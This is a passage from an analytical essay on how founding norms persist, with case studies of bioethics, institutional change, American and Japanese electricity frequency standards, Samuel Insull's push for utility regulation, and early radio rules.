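American homes stay at 120 volts without anyone defending the standard, because changing the voltage would mean replacing appliances. Many norms aren't built into equipment in this way. A rule about what physicists may publish, or how doctors should treat the dying, lasts only while people keep teaching it, paying to maintain it and correcting those who break it. On a third view, founders therefore have lasting influence mainly through the organisations, laws and budgets they leave behind.

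The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that even people who benefit from an arrangement must keep mobilising political support for it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, finds that durable public policies encourage large organisations that are expensive to set up, benefit organised groups, and make promises that people plan their lives around. American pensioners, for example, readily mobilise to defend Social Security, the federal pension, but poor families receiving cash assistance were too weak and scattered to stop Congress overhauling it in 1996.

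### How bioethicists took over medical ethics

The founders of bioethics built the field with the help of an institute and a budget. This history comes from *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, published by Open Philanthropy, which is a funder and so has some interest in finding that funding works. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. Heart transplants and research scandals then raised questions that the profession mostly didn't want to spend time on. A small group, many of them theologians or philosophers, took up those questions full-time.

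The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start one institute for medical ethics, the Hastings Center, and in 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for another, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early recruits wrote the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for research on people, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, so there was no market for textbooks. By 1984, 84 per cent required one. Teachers used *Principles* because it was already available, and generations of doctors learned to think in terms of its four principles: autonomy, justice, beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm).

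Hospital ethics committees spread in a similar way. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 larger hospitals, only 4.3 per cent had one. A presidential commission published a model bill for setting them up, and by 1985 the figure was 60 per cent, though a jump that large may partly reflect differences between surveys. In 1988 the main accrediting body began to require a committee or its equivalent, and now virtually every American hospital has one. Most hospitals already had a committee by 1988, so the requirement can't explain why committees first spread, but it helps explain why a hospital that has lost interest in ethics still has one.

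Early funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on bioethics. Open Philanthropy thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but admits that this is hard to know. In Britain and the Netherlands, by contrast, medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, so bioethicists remained second-tier advisers. The American founders needed an institute, but they also needed medical societies to have lost that authority, which gives some support to the view that circumstances decide the outcome.

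### Collingridge's dilemma

Founders also have to guess what a technology will do. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now named after him. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Later the harm is obvious, but by then change is slow and expensive. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of the car, but nobody could predict the air pollution it would cause.

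The companies, habits and investments that make late change difficult also make early norms last. So founders have the most influence early on, when they know the least, and a norm that lasts may turn out to be a mistake.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling think Collingridge's admirers have neglected his advice for people in this position. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. If nobody knows what a correction will cost, the option with low fixed costs is safer, since abandoning it wastes less. For the same reason, he preferred systems made of many small units to those that depend on a few very large ones.

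For norms, this suggests that founders should spend less effort on a rule's content and more on deciding who will review it and how they can change it. But successors who can correct a bad rule can also discard a good one. If a founder has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two rules, leaving the choice to successors improves the odds only if they would pick the better rule more than 60 per cent of the time. Successors will know more than the founder did, but they may also have a financial stake in the choice.

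The dilemma is less severe in practice than it sounds, because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out, a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine may still emit pollutants that regulators understand. Even where failures are hard to predict, as in civil aviation, engineers and operators have built precautions into equipment, procedures and training, and fatal accidents have fallen for decades. The article's harder cases include technologies with diffuse and poorly defined capabilities, and risks that depend on how people respond to an invention. Many general-purpose technologies are like this in their early years, so the people who set norms for them face a more severe form of the dilemma.

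### Changing a rule without repealing it

An organisation can outlive its founders while the rule it maintains changes. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2005 book on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen complain that other scholars understate such change by treating it as minor adjustment. Mahoney and Thelen take four kinds of gradual change from Streeck and Thelen's work.

Displacement means that new rules replace old ones. A legislature can replace rules in a day, but people can also gradually abandon them for a rival set without any repeal. In China and Cuba, markets developed in competition with state control, and more and more people moved to them.

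Layering means adding new rules to old ones, which can eventually change how the whole arrangement works. Britain's Labour Party began in 1900 committed to abolishing the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament, but never did so. Successive governments cut the chamber's powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and later removed most of the members who had inherited their seats.

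In drift, a rule stays the same but has a different effect because circumstances have changed. As Japan's population moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats there too. Hacker stresses that drift is often deliberate. A little-noticed clause in a 1974 American law exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and from then on they could keep the states out just by blocking amendments.

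Conversion, or putting an old rule to a new use, can also happen to whole organisations. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders gradually turned it into a broader community organisation as society became more secular.

Hacker lists formal revision instead of displacement. He also expects drift where rules leave little room for interpretation, while Mahoney and Thelen expect it where rules leave a lot. All three agree that conversion is easier when the people applying a rule have wide discretion. A founder's precise rule is harder to convert than a phrase like "the public interest", but it may become irrelevant as circumstances change.

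Discretion can also make a rule stronger. In 1964 Congress created a commission to police job discrimination and deliberately gave it very weak powers. Officials and civil rights groups then took cases to the courts, whose broad rulings helped produce one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

*Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies* (Thelen 2009) describes a training system that lasted but came to help the people its founders had meant to weaken. In 1897 Germany's authoritarian government set up a system of vocational training under the control of independent artisans, whom it wanted to strengthen as a political counterweight to a revolutionary workers' movement. The core of the system survived two world wars and several changes of regime, but by the late twentieth century it had become a foundation of union strength and of cooperation between unions and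 employers.

The German case counts against the simplest version of the organisational view. Founding an organisation may be the best way to make a norm last, but it also gives the organisation's later leaders control over the norm.

### The limits of self-policing

Many early norms start as agreements among experts. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that such agreements have rarely, if ever, been enough, especially once a technology has left the laboratory. They draw on American experience with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and forensic science.

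Their earliest example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Europe for New York. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months scientists in several countries saw that it might lead to a weapon. From the spring of 1939 Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing new results on fission. Some refused. He then proposed that physicists submit papers to journals as usual, to record who had found what first, and that editors hold some back until it was safe to publish.

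The second plan made keeping quiet much less of a personal sacrifice, since physicists would still get credit for their discoveries. But it was still voluntary, and a restraint norm that only some people follow can be counterproductive. Enough papers disappeared from the journal *Physical Review* for Soviet physicists to notice. They took the silence as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed their government harder to take fission seriously.

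Nuclear secrecy took hold once the state imposed it. The army enforced it during the wartime bomb project, and in 1946 Congress made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. Enforcement made the norm last, but it did not achieve its main purpose, since the Soviet Union built a bomb within a few years, partly with the help of espionage. Officials also used the system to silence critics.

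The polygraph, or lie detector, is a closer comparison because the same technology was used in settings with different gatekeepers. In 1922 a judge rejected a polygraph test as evidence in a murder trial, which led to a rule that courts should admit only techniques that scientists generally accept. Scientists repeatedly organised to oppose the device's use in court, and judges have largely kept it out. But a 1983 government report estimated that Americans were taking more than a million polygraph tests a year for jobs outside the federal government. Scientists' doubts applied to both uses, but only the courts had someone with the power to act on them. The comparison isn't perfect, since a criminal trial calls for stronger evidence than a hiring decision.

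Aidinoff and Kaiser chose their three cases to make a point, so the cases can't show that self-policing always fails. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives some support to their claim about the laboratory. It finds that societies have managed the risks of research itself better than many risks of technologies already in wide use.

Experts' rules can also become law. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California recommended safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) drew extensively on these recommendations in its 1976 guidelines for the research it funded, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and added requirements. Similarly, when Congress required local boards to review federally funded research on people, it formalised practices that the NIH had developed in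 its own research centres.

Officials who need a rule quickly will probably start from a text that already exists. When they do, the founders supply the rule's content and the state makes it last, so both views are partly right.

### Where the three views part

The three views disagree about whether a norm would have arisen anyway. If isolated groups working on the same technology arrive at the same rule, circumstances probably produced it, whereas if they arrive at different rules and each region keeps whatever its first movers happened to choose, that supports the view that founders set norms. The organisational view is compatible with either origin. Its supporters would expect the surviving proposals to be those that a legislature, funder or professional body took up, even if more eminent people backed the alternatives.

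Another disagreement is whether a norm survives when it costs its followers money. If people keep following a founder's rule at a loss, with no penalty for dropping it, the founder has probably shaped what they value or expect of one another. If they drop it as soon as keeping it costs more than switching, circumstances determine what they do. If they follow it only where someone can punish them or make up their losses, that supports the organisational view. A rule that has always been profitable to follow provides no evidence on this question.

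A norm can also keep its name after the practice it describes has changed. The founders' view has the strongest support if people still do what the founders intended after several changes of leadership. If practice shifts in the same direction everywhere as costs change, regardless of who is in charge, that favours the view that circumstances shape norms. If practice shifts after a change in who runs the organisation, while costs and technology stay the same, that favours the organisational view.

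Finally, the views differ on whether a norm needs an enforcer. The best test is what happens when a norm loses its enforcer, for instance because a court strikes down a law or an agency loses its budget. If people soon abandon the norm although following it is no harder or more expensive than before, the enforcer was sustaining it. If they carry on, the explanation depends on what they would choose if they were starting again. If they would choose the same rule, circumstances are enough to explain why it lasts. If they would choose a different one but find it too hard or expensive to switch, the founders' choice is still shaping what they do.

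## Electricity: supply frequency and the regulated monopoly

American electricity companies still follow two norms proposed in the 1890s. The first is a coordination norm, the 60-cycle supply. The second is a governance norm, under which a private company has a monopoly in its territory and a state commission controls its prices. Engineers at Westinghouse usually get the credit for the first, and Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company, for the second. In both cases there is some evidence about what would have happened without these people.

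### How a generator's design sets its frequency

A generator makes alternating current by moving magnetic poles and coils of wire past each other. Each time a pair of poles, one north and one south, passes a coil, the current completes one cycle. The frequency in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), is therefore the number of pole pairs times the revolutions per minute, divided by 60.

One of Westinghouse's earliest commercial generators had eight poles, so it produced four cycles per turn. At 2,000 turns a minute, its frequency was 4 × 2,000 ÷ 60 = 133⅓ Hz. The company's engineers counted alternations per minute, two to each cycle, which gave them a round 16,000. *The Technical Story of the Frequencies* (1918), a history by Lamme, a Westinghouse engineer who took part, attributes the choice partly to ease of construction. Thomson-Houston, a rival company, used 15,000 alternations, or 125 Hz,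 and Lamme didn't know why.

In 1891 AEG of Berlin and Oerlikon of Zurich sent power 175 kilometres from Lauffen, on the river Neckar, to an exhibition in Frankfurt. The Lauffen generator had 32 poles, or 16 pairs, and turned 150 times a minute, so it ran at 16 × 150 ÷ 60 = 40 Hz. Oerlikon also wanted a power station at Hochfelden to supply its own factory. According to Neidhöfer, it used the same type of machine there, but mounted it on a vertical shaft and ran it at 187.5 revolutions a minute, which gives 50 Hz. Manufacturers often reused designs in this way, and each new speed produced a new frequency.

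The promoters of the Niagara Falls power station first fixed the generator speed at 250 revolutions a minute, so the frequency depended on the number of poles, which was disputed. Their engineer George Forbes designed a generator with eight poles, for 16⅔ Hz. Westinghouse proposed 16, for 33⅓ Hz. Someone Lamme doesn't name suggested 12 as a compromise, and the station opened in 1895 at 25 Hz (6 pairs of poles × 250 ÷ 60).

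### Why lamps and motors needed different frequencies

Lamps flicker if the frequency is too low, because they dim slightly each time the current passes through zero. In Westinghouse's tests for Niagara, incandescent lamps flickered very badly at 16⅔ Hz and hardly at all at 33⅓ Hz. Arc lamps needed about 42 Hz. Higher frequencies also allowed lighter and cheaper transformers, because a transformer's core needs less iron when the current reverses faster.

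Low frequencies suited slow steam engines. An engine turning 80 times a minute, coupled directly to its generator, would have needed 200 poles to produce 133⅓ Hz, which engineers thought practically impossible. At 60 Hz it would have needed 90. Long transmission lines also held their voltage better at low frequencies.

Higher frequencies caused the most trouble in rotary converters, which turned alternating current into direct current. In these machines, brushes collect current from a spinning ring of copper bars, and a point on the ring travels from one brush position to the next in half a cycle. Engineers in the 1890s thought the ring's surface could safely move at up to 75 feet a second. At 60 Hz, half a cycle lasts 1/120 of a second, so the brushes could be only 7½ inches apart, with room for about 36 bars between them. In a 600-volt machine, that put almost 17 volts between neighbouring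 bars on average and considerably more at the peak, and the current was liable to arc across. At 25 Hz, the brushes could be 18 inches apart at the same surface speed.

According to Neidhöfer, power equipment worked best at about 25 Hz, lighting needed at least 42 Hz, and transformers worked best at 60 Hz or more. A company that wanted one frequency for everything had to compromise, probably somewhere between 40 and 70 Hz, but its engineers could still choose within that range.

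### Who chose 60 and who chose 50

At Westinghouse, L. B. Stillwell did the study behind the choice of 60 Hz. According to Lamme, Stillwell compared likely engine speeds, transformers and arc lighting, and found that 7,200 alternations a minute, or 60 Hz, was about as high as the engines would allow. Owen also discusses the work of Lamme and of Charles Scott, another Westinghouse engineer. Owen dates the decision to 1891, while Lamme says it originated in about 1890. Neidhöfer mentions Nikola Tesla as the company's consultant, but Lamme says that Westinghouse did not adopt 60 Hz to promote Tesla's motor. The company had set the motor aside in 1890 because no suitable supply existed to run it.

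The origin of 50 Hz is less clear. Owen credits it to AEG, and Neidhöfer to Oerlikon. In September 1891 AEG's chief electrical engineer, Michael von Dolivo-Dobrowolsky, told a congress in Frankfurt that he preferred 30 to 40 Hz for motors, with higher values in special cases. Neidhöfer's evidence for Oerlikon is that, according to an 1895 textbook, its engineer Charles Brown designed the alternators for Hochfelden and two other stations in 1890. But the date of the design doesn't establish when Oerlikon chose 50 Hz, because the same design ran at 40 Hz at Lauffen. Neidhöfer also writes that Oerlikon had only "just decided" on 50 Hz for its factory when Dolivo-Dobrowolsky spoke. The safest reading is that Brown designed the machine first, and that Oerlikon arrived at 50 Hz by picking a new speed for it in 1890 or 1891.

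AEG's later role is clearer. In 1896 its general manager, Emil Rathenau, wrote that the firm had settled on 50 Hz for a large station at Rheinfelden "after thorough investigations". By then most European manufacturers were already making motors and arc lamps for 50 Hz, which was a reason to choose it. AEG later built 50 Hz municipal stations in many places. Neidhöfer thinks 60 Hz looked less attractive in Europe because the Americans seemed to need a second frequency, 25 Hz, alongside it.

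The Lauffen demonstration was the most celebrated power transmission of its day, but its 40 Hz frequency did not become the standard. The town of Heilbronn, which took over the station's supply, was stuck with 40 Hz until 1925 and could not expand into the 50 Hz market around it.

### How 60 Hz nearly lost

After Niagara, American opinion shifted towards 25 Hz, which suited the converters that most of the big city companies relied on. Lamme recalled that engineers pitied the stations already committed to 60 Hz. He wrote that at one time he was almost alone in believing that 60 Hz converters had much of a future.

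Later machines made 60 Hz more practical. After two or three years of tests, engineers found that converters could safely run 20 to 25 per cent faster, which made room for 45 bars between brush positions and greatly reduced the arcing. From about 1903 steam turbines replaced slow engines. Turbines work best at high speed, and a generator must have at least one pair of poles, so it can turn no faster than 1,500 times a minute at 25 Hz but can reach 3,600 at 60 Hz. The higher frequency also gave factories a wider choice of motor speeds. At 25 Hz a small motor could run only at about 750 or 1,500 revolutions a minute, while 60 Hz offered 720, 900, 1,200 and 1,800.

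Nobody could have known in 1890 that turbines would favour Stillwell's choice of 60 Hz, but the failure of 40 Hz suggests that the early choice still mattered. General Electric introduced a 40 Hz system to replace both 25 and 60 Hz, and Lamme thought it a fair compromise for nearly everything. He wrote that it failed because it came "just a little too late", when companies already had too much 25 Hz equipment and engineers preferred to work on improving 60 Hz.

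Lamme was describing his own company's success and tended to see sound engineering in it, but he thought that 50 and 25 Hz might have served as well in the early days as 60 and 25 Hz, and that the difference would have been small in any case. Another manufacturer was selling 66⅔ Hz, which is half of 133⅓. So without Stillwell, America would probably still have settled on a frequency between about 50 and 67 Hz.

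In Europe, 50 Hz spread without anyone enforcing it, as one would expect of a coordination norm. The German association of electrical engineers only recommended 25 and 50 Hz in its first rules in 1902, because its committee feared that anything stronger would interfere with manufacturers. It dropped 25 Hz with effect from 1914 and declared 50 Hz the standard only in 1930, long after the choice had been settled in practice. Britain was an exception, completing its move to 50 Hz only after the Second World War, through a national grid that the government had set up in the 1920s. A 1914 report listed 41 generating stations and eight frequencies in central London alone. These separate systems had little to gain from matching each other until somebody proposed to connect them.

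### Japan's two frequencies

Japan's split between 50 Hz in the east and 60 Hz in the west comes closest to an experiment, because both regions are under one government. Tokyo's main electricity company bought 50 Hz generators from the German company AEG, while Osaka's bought 60 Hz machines from General Electric, as Tweney recounts in *How a Legacy From the 1800s Is Making Tokyo Dark Today*. Both frequencies have since powered an advanced industrial economy.

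There is no sign that either company meant to set a standard for half a country when it bought its machinery. The order of purchase probably mattered less than the size of the Osaka company and the wish of smaller companies to connect to it. The Keage station in Kyoto, for example, bought four 50 Hz generators from Siemens in 1897, yet Kyoto is now in the 60 Hz half.

To send power from one half of Japan to the other, engineers have to convert it to direct current and then back to alternating current at the other frequency. In March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami shut down 11 reactors, the west could send only about 1 gigawatt (GW) to the east through the converter stations. According to METI, Japan's economy ministry, capacity rose from 1.2 to 2.1 GW in March 2021 and should reach 3 GW in the fiscal year that ends in March 2028. *The Construction and System Study of the Higashi-Shimizu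 Frequency Converter Station* (2026) describes an extension that will supply 0.6 GW of the planned increase and is due to start operating in 2028. The other 0.3 GW will come from a station at Shin-Sakuma, which Mitsubishi Electric expects to be in service by the end of March 2028.

The cost of Japan's frequency split is hard to separate from the cost of its other grid bottlenecks. *Advancement of the Long-Term Transmission Expansion Plan for Achieving Carbon Neutrality* (Goto, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the national plan for stronger links between regions at 6–7 trillion yen (about $40–47 billion), but most of those links join regions with the same frequency. For example, a second line between the regions around Nagoya and Osaka, both at 60 Hz, will double the capacity between them from 3 to 6 GW for about 59 billion yen. All the converters between the two halves of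 the country will have half that 6 GW capacity in 2028.

The purchases of the 1890s explain how the split began but not why Japan kept it. *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* contrasts the country with Germany, where a European grid began to form in the 1920s, while in Japan the two frequencies hindered a national one. The two halves of Japan had comparable weight, so neither had an obvious reason to change.

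### Warren's clock and California's change

For its first 25 years, 60 Hz was only approximate. In 1915 Henry Warren, an engineer in Massachusetts, connected a clock driven by an electric motor to Boston's supply and found that it lost 10 to 15 minutes a day. Such a motor turns in step with the current, so Warren told the power company that its frequency was about half a cycle per second too low, which would account for a loss of 12 minutes a day. The company replied that its instruments were correct, but one of its research engineers took the complaint seriously and helped Warren set up a demonstration, according to IEEE Spectrum.

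On 23 October 1916 Warren installed a master clock in the generating station. It had two hands on one dial, one driven by a pendulum and the other by a motor running on the station's current. If the motor's hand fell behind, the generators were running slow, and the operators could speed them up until the hands matched. Until the late 1940s, clocks from Warren's company regulated more than 95 per cent of American power lines.

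Warren wanted to sell household clocks, which needed a steady supply frequency to keep time. Power companies cooperated because they were starting to connect their systems, which requires generators to keep in step, and because they earned money from every clock. Warren later estimated that the clocks of 100,000 customers would bring a company $75,000 a year. Demand for a steady frequency was so strong that someone else would probably have supplied a device to regulate it before long. Atomic clocks have since replaced Warren's device, and the frequency is still kept exact.

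His household clocks also made the frequency harder to change, including in Los Angeles. In 1893 General Electric let its on-site engineer, Louis Bell, choose the frequency for its Californian plant at Mill Creek, east of the city. According to Gizmodo's *Before 1948, LA's Power Grid Was Incompatible*, Bell could have used Westinghouse's 60 Hz but chose the 50 Hz that AEG favoured. General Electric switched to 60 Hz a year later. By Neidhöfer's account Mill Creek soon followed, but much of Southern California had built on 50 Hz and kept it. Bell perhaps has the best claim of any engineer in this story to have changed an outcome single-handed, apparently without realising it.

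Los Angeles's own power department was the first to switch from 50 Hz, because it wanted electricity from the new Boulder (now Hoover) Dam, which would arrive at 60 Hz. Invention & Technology's *The Y1936 Problem* (2000) reports that the department budgeted $3.25 million to switch 285,000 customers. Most appliances worked equally well at both frequencies, but a 50 Hz clock would gain 12 minutes an hour at 60 Hz, and greater Los Angeles had about 125,000 of these clocks. The department hired a firm to convert or replace every electric clock free of charge. The work took 18 months. The city ended up with 55,000 clocks that no one could convert and dumped most of them in the harbour.

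Southern California Edison, the region's largest supplier, waited longer. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Opinion and Order* (1949) records that the state commission authorised the company's change in July 1945. The company finished in October 1948, after altering or exchanging 475,000 clocks, 380,000 light fittings and 58,000 refrigerators. The work cost $34.4 million, more than a third of a year's revenue, or about $45 for each of its 765,000 customers. The city had budgeted about $11 a head 12 years earlier. Inflation and differences between the two systems explain some of the gap, but the delay had also given people time to buy more equipment that depended on 50 Hz.

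Even so, the change was possible. The company's own engineers, Tice, Kroneberg and colleagues (1948), noted in *A system frequency change* that much of the equipment needed little or no alteration. Southern California also had two advantages that Japan lacked. It was a small 50 Hz island beside a very large 60 Hz grid, so it had much to gain from joining, and a single company could make the decision for most of the territory.

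### Insull's bargain

Samuel Insull had worked with Thomas Edison before taking over the Chicago company. On 7 June 1898, as president of the National Electric Light Association, the industry's main trade body, he told its members they should ask for state control of their prices. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints much of the speech.

Insull's case rested on the cost of borrowing. A power company has to spend heavily on plant and cables before it sells anything, so interest is a large part of its costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a station costs $1 million, sells 2 million kilowatt-hours a year, and spends $100,000 a year on fuel and wages. If investors demand 8 per cent, it has to charge 9 cents a kilowatt-hour. If they feel safe enough to accept 5 per cent, it can charge 7.5 cents. If two companies each build a $1 million station to serve the same customers,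 and investors want 8 per cent from both, the price has to be 13 cents. Insull concluded that competition "frightens the investor" and that rival companies always merged eventually, leaving the merged company to recover the cost of the duplicated plant.

Insull therefore proposed that each company get exclusive control of a territory and that, in return, public bodies fix its charges at cost plus a reasonable profit. This would protect customers from monopoly prices and investors from competition. He also hoped to head off a movement for cities to own their electricity supply, which he described to his audience as a step towards "municipal socialism".

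According to Bradley, most of the other executives opposed Insull. The association set up a committee to promote the idea, but seven years later only Massachusetts had an electricity commission, and its powers were merely advisory. The industry was also divided on many other issues. At the association's 1902 convention, Henry Doherty, who wanted companies to serve only the most profitable customers, physically wrestled one of Insull's allies for control of the chalkboard.

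In 1907 both the association and the National Civic Federation, a body of business, labour and political leaders, published recommendations for state commissions. On 9 July Wisconsin gave a commission power over utility rates, and New York set up its own commissions that year. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence* calls 1907 a "perfect storm" that included a financial panic, which made it harder for cities to borrow. The panic came in October, so it can't have caused Wisconsin's law, but it may have helped to persuade other states, most of which followed within about a decade.

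### Would the commissions have come without Insull?

The historian Forrest McDonald argues in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (1958) that Insull fought effectively for regulation and that reformers were unjust to treat him later as the villain. This view has some merit, since Insull had the argument for regulation ready nine years early and spent those years persuading an industry that could have blocked it. But McDonald was preparing a biography of Insull and relied heavily on Insull's memoirs, letters and speeches, lent by the family, so he would naturally find Insull at the center of events.

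Other evidence weakens the case for Insull's influence. The idea was not new. Massachusetts had created a board of gas commissioners in 1885, under an act that Bradley says the Boston Gas Company largely drafted, and Insull himself cited exclusive franchises in Europe. If his personal influence had been decisive, one might expect his home state to have led the way, but Illinois set up its commission only in 1913. The economist John Commons, who worked on the Civic Federation's study, drafted the Wisconsin law. Wisconsin was a stronghold of the Progressives, reformers who wanted government to restrain big business, and it already had a commission for railways.

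Even the origin of the Federation's study is disputed. McDonald credits Insull, but the sociologists McGuire and Granovetter (1999) report in *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure* that Commons and another writer pointed to United Gas Improvement, a holding company with interests in Philadelphia.

McGuire and Granovetter give more weight to a network than to one man. Insull and several other utility heads had known one another since they worked at Edison's factory in New York, and together they ran the industry's associations. McGuire and Granovetter conclude from the participants' private papers that these executives and the Federation's leaders deliberately steered the study towards private companies under state control.

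Private power company executives had good reason to worry about city-owned suppliers. Publicly owned suppliers doubled their sales between 1902 and 1907 and came to run 27 per cent of the country's public supply systems, though most were small and together they made only 8 per cent of sales. Nearly every scholarly study of the period before 1905 finds that publicly owned suppliers charged less than private companies for service at least as good. Private companies had already tried bribing officials, selling below cost and persuading General Electric not to supply cities. Insull's reasoning hadn't changed since 1898, but regulation looked better to executives in 1907, mainly because public ownership had become more likely.

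The cost of capital explains part of the outcome. Two sets of cables down every street are wasteful, so most places were likely to end up with one supplier. But the shortage of investment that Insull feared was slow to appear. American output nearly quadrupled between 1900 and 1910, and prices fell, for most of that time without state commissions. More than half the electricity distributed in 1907 still came from small systems that served a single factory or building, or a few neighbours. High capital costs also do not determine who should own the one supplier, and in Scandinavia, Germany and the Netherlands, public ownership became the norm.

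As with frequency, circumstances limited the options, and people chose among them. Without Insull, Wisconsin and New York would probably have regulated their utilities at about the same time, since reformers there had their own reasons. The terms might well have been less generous to the companies, with weaker protection for their territories or profits, and more cities might have bought out their suppliers. Most plausibly, Insull contributed by preparing the industry to accept regulation and having a draft of the terms ready when politicians came to favor it.

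### What restructuring left in place

Insull's group of companies collapsed in 1932, and he fled to Greece. Prosecutors brought him back in 1934, and juries acquitted him. The commissions continued to regulate utilities, because by then state law required utilities to submit to them. In 1935 Congress added federal control of holding companies and interstate power sales but left local customers' rates to the states.

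The larger change began in 1978, when Congress required utilities to buy power from certain independent producers. In 1996 the federal energy regulator ordered the owners of transmission lines to carry other companies' power on equal terms, and over the next few years many states allowed customers to choose their supplier. California's power crisis of 2000–01 led several states to stop or reverse these reforms.

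By 2026 the exclusive territory covered less than it once had. In Texas and Pennsylvania, among other states, companies compete to generate electricity and sell it to households. In most of the Southeast, a single company in each territory still generates, delivers and sells it. But almost everywhere a single company owns the local wires, and where that company is private, a state commission normally sets its charges to cover its costs and a reasonable return, much as Insull proposed. The local monopoly on wires fits the view that circumstances decide what lasts, because wires are the most wasteful part of the system to duplicate. Private ownership under a commission fits that view less well, because Nebraska has the same wires and the same need for capital, yet public bodies and cooperatives supply its customers.

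## Radio: the public-interest rule and the failed ban on advertising

Guglielmo Marconi's company set one of the first important rules of radio, and governments overturned it within a decade. From about 1901, Marconi operators refused, except in emergencies, to exchange messages with ships that used rival equipment. The company leased its sets to shipowners together with an operator, partly because the British Post Office had a legal monopoly on carrying telegrams for payment. Leasing let the company treat the messages as internal business. The company also had the most coastal stations, so a shipowner who chose another maker's set would find few stations willing to answer. It was deliberately using the kind of feedback that had spread the QWERTY keyboard.

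Other governments didn't want a British company to control communication at sea. Germany, which had wireless manufacturers of its own, called a conference in Berlin in 1903 and a larger one in 1906. Nearly 30 countries signed the 1906 convention, which required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of the equipment they used. A London conference in 1912, a few weeks after the Titanic sank, extended this requirement to messages between ships.

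Despite its head start, Marconi could not keep its rule once the governments that licensed coastal stations acted together. The rule that replaced it has outlasted all the equipment of 1906. It is a coordination norm, since every ship gains when every station answers.

### One conference, two rules

American broadcasting grew so fast in the winter of 1921–22 that stations were soon interfering with each other's signals. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, told a conference in Washington in February 1922 that more than 600,000 people owned receiving sets, up from fewer than 50,000 a year earlier. Of the conference's 13 members, seven came from the federal government, three came from universities, and none was there to represent a broadcasting company.

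Hoover's opening speech included early versions of both the public-interest rule and the advertising ban. He said it was of "primary public interest" to decide who should broadcast and what they should transmit, and that it was "inconceivable" to let radio drown in "advertising chatter". Dempsey notes in *The American System* that Hoover often gets credit for introducing the public-interest idea to broadcasting. But the conference also called radio a "public utility", and state commissions were already using similar language to decide which railways and power companies could operate.

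Taste was one reason for the advertising ban, and a shortage of wavelengths was another. According to the report in the Radio Service Bulletin, the members struggled to find enough wavelengths even for the services people most wanted, and they expected direct advertising to take up many more. They allowed "toll broadcasting", in which a station charges other people to use its transmitter, but ranked it below government, public and private broadcasting. They proposed an average range of 50 miles for toll stations, against 600 for government ones. An advertiser could announce only its name and the station's call letters, which removed most of the reason to buy airtime.

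### Why stations began to advertise

Before 1922 some broadcasters avoided advertising out of embarrassment. In 1916 the inventor Lee de Forest promoted his company's products on his New York station, but stopped after engineers at Western Electric criticised him. White points out in *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)* that Western Electric belonged to AT&T, the telephone company that became the main promoter of paid broadcasting in 1922.

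On 28 August 1922 AT&T's New York station, WEAF, broadcast a 15-minute talk promoting an apartment complex. It is often called the first radio commercial, but White lists earlier cases. In 1920 Frank Bremer reportedly leased an amateur station in Jersey City to a newspaper, and in April 1922 a Massachusetts station broadcast a programme sponsored by the Packard Motor Company. Several people had the idea independently, so paid broadcasting would almost certainly have come without WEAF.

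AT&T at first turned away advertisers that might offend listeners. WAAM, a Newark station, quietly sold airtime to some of them for cash, though it worried that regulators might shut it down.

General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), three of the largest broadcasters, did not sell airtime for several years because AT&T interpreted its patent agreements with them as forbidding it. Their losses grew as their programmes became more ambitious. In 1925 they formed a committee to study whether they could continue without advertising, and it concluded that "there is no way". The agreements broke down at around the same time, which left the three companies free to sell airtime. They had complied at a loss while AT&T could enforce the restriction, which fits the organisational view, although until then the broadcasts had also helped them sell radio sets.

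### The search for another source of money

A broadcaster could not charge listeners directly, because anyone with a receiver could listen. In 1898 a London electrical weekly had already objected that "no one wants to pay for shouting to the world". In 1922 two magazine writers proposed coin-operated receivers. Others suggested endowments from rich donors, like the ones Andrew Carnegie gave to libraries.

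RCA and other manufacturers considered funding programmes through a levy on their own sales of radio equipment. Many people suspected the companies of planning a monopoly. The writer Austin Lescarboura pointed out that a manufacturer earns money from a set only once, while the buyer expects programmes for years. As sales slowed, the levy would bring in less, but the audience would not shrink.

The federal government might also have paid for broadcasting. In 1921 Will Hays, the Postmaster General, took up a plan for the Post Office to broadcast news and entertainment across the country. Hays resigned early in 1922, and his successors showed little interest. His departure may have mattered, but by the end of that year more than 500 private stations were broadcasting at no cost to taxpayers, which would have weakened the case for the plan anyway.

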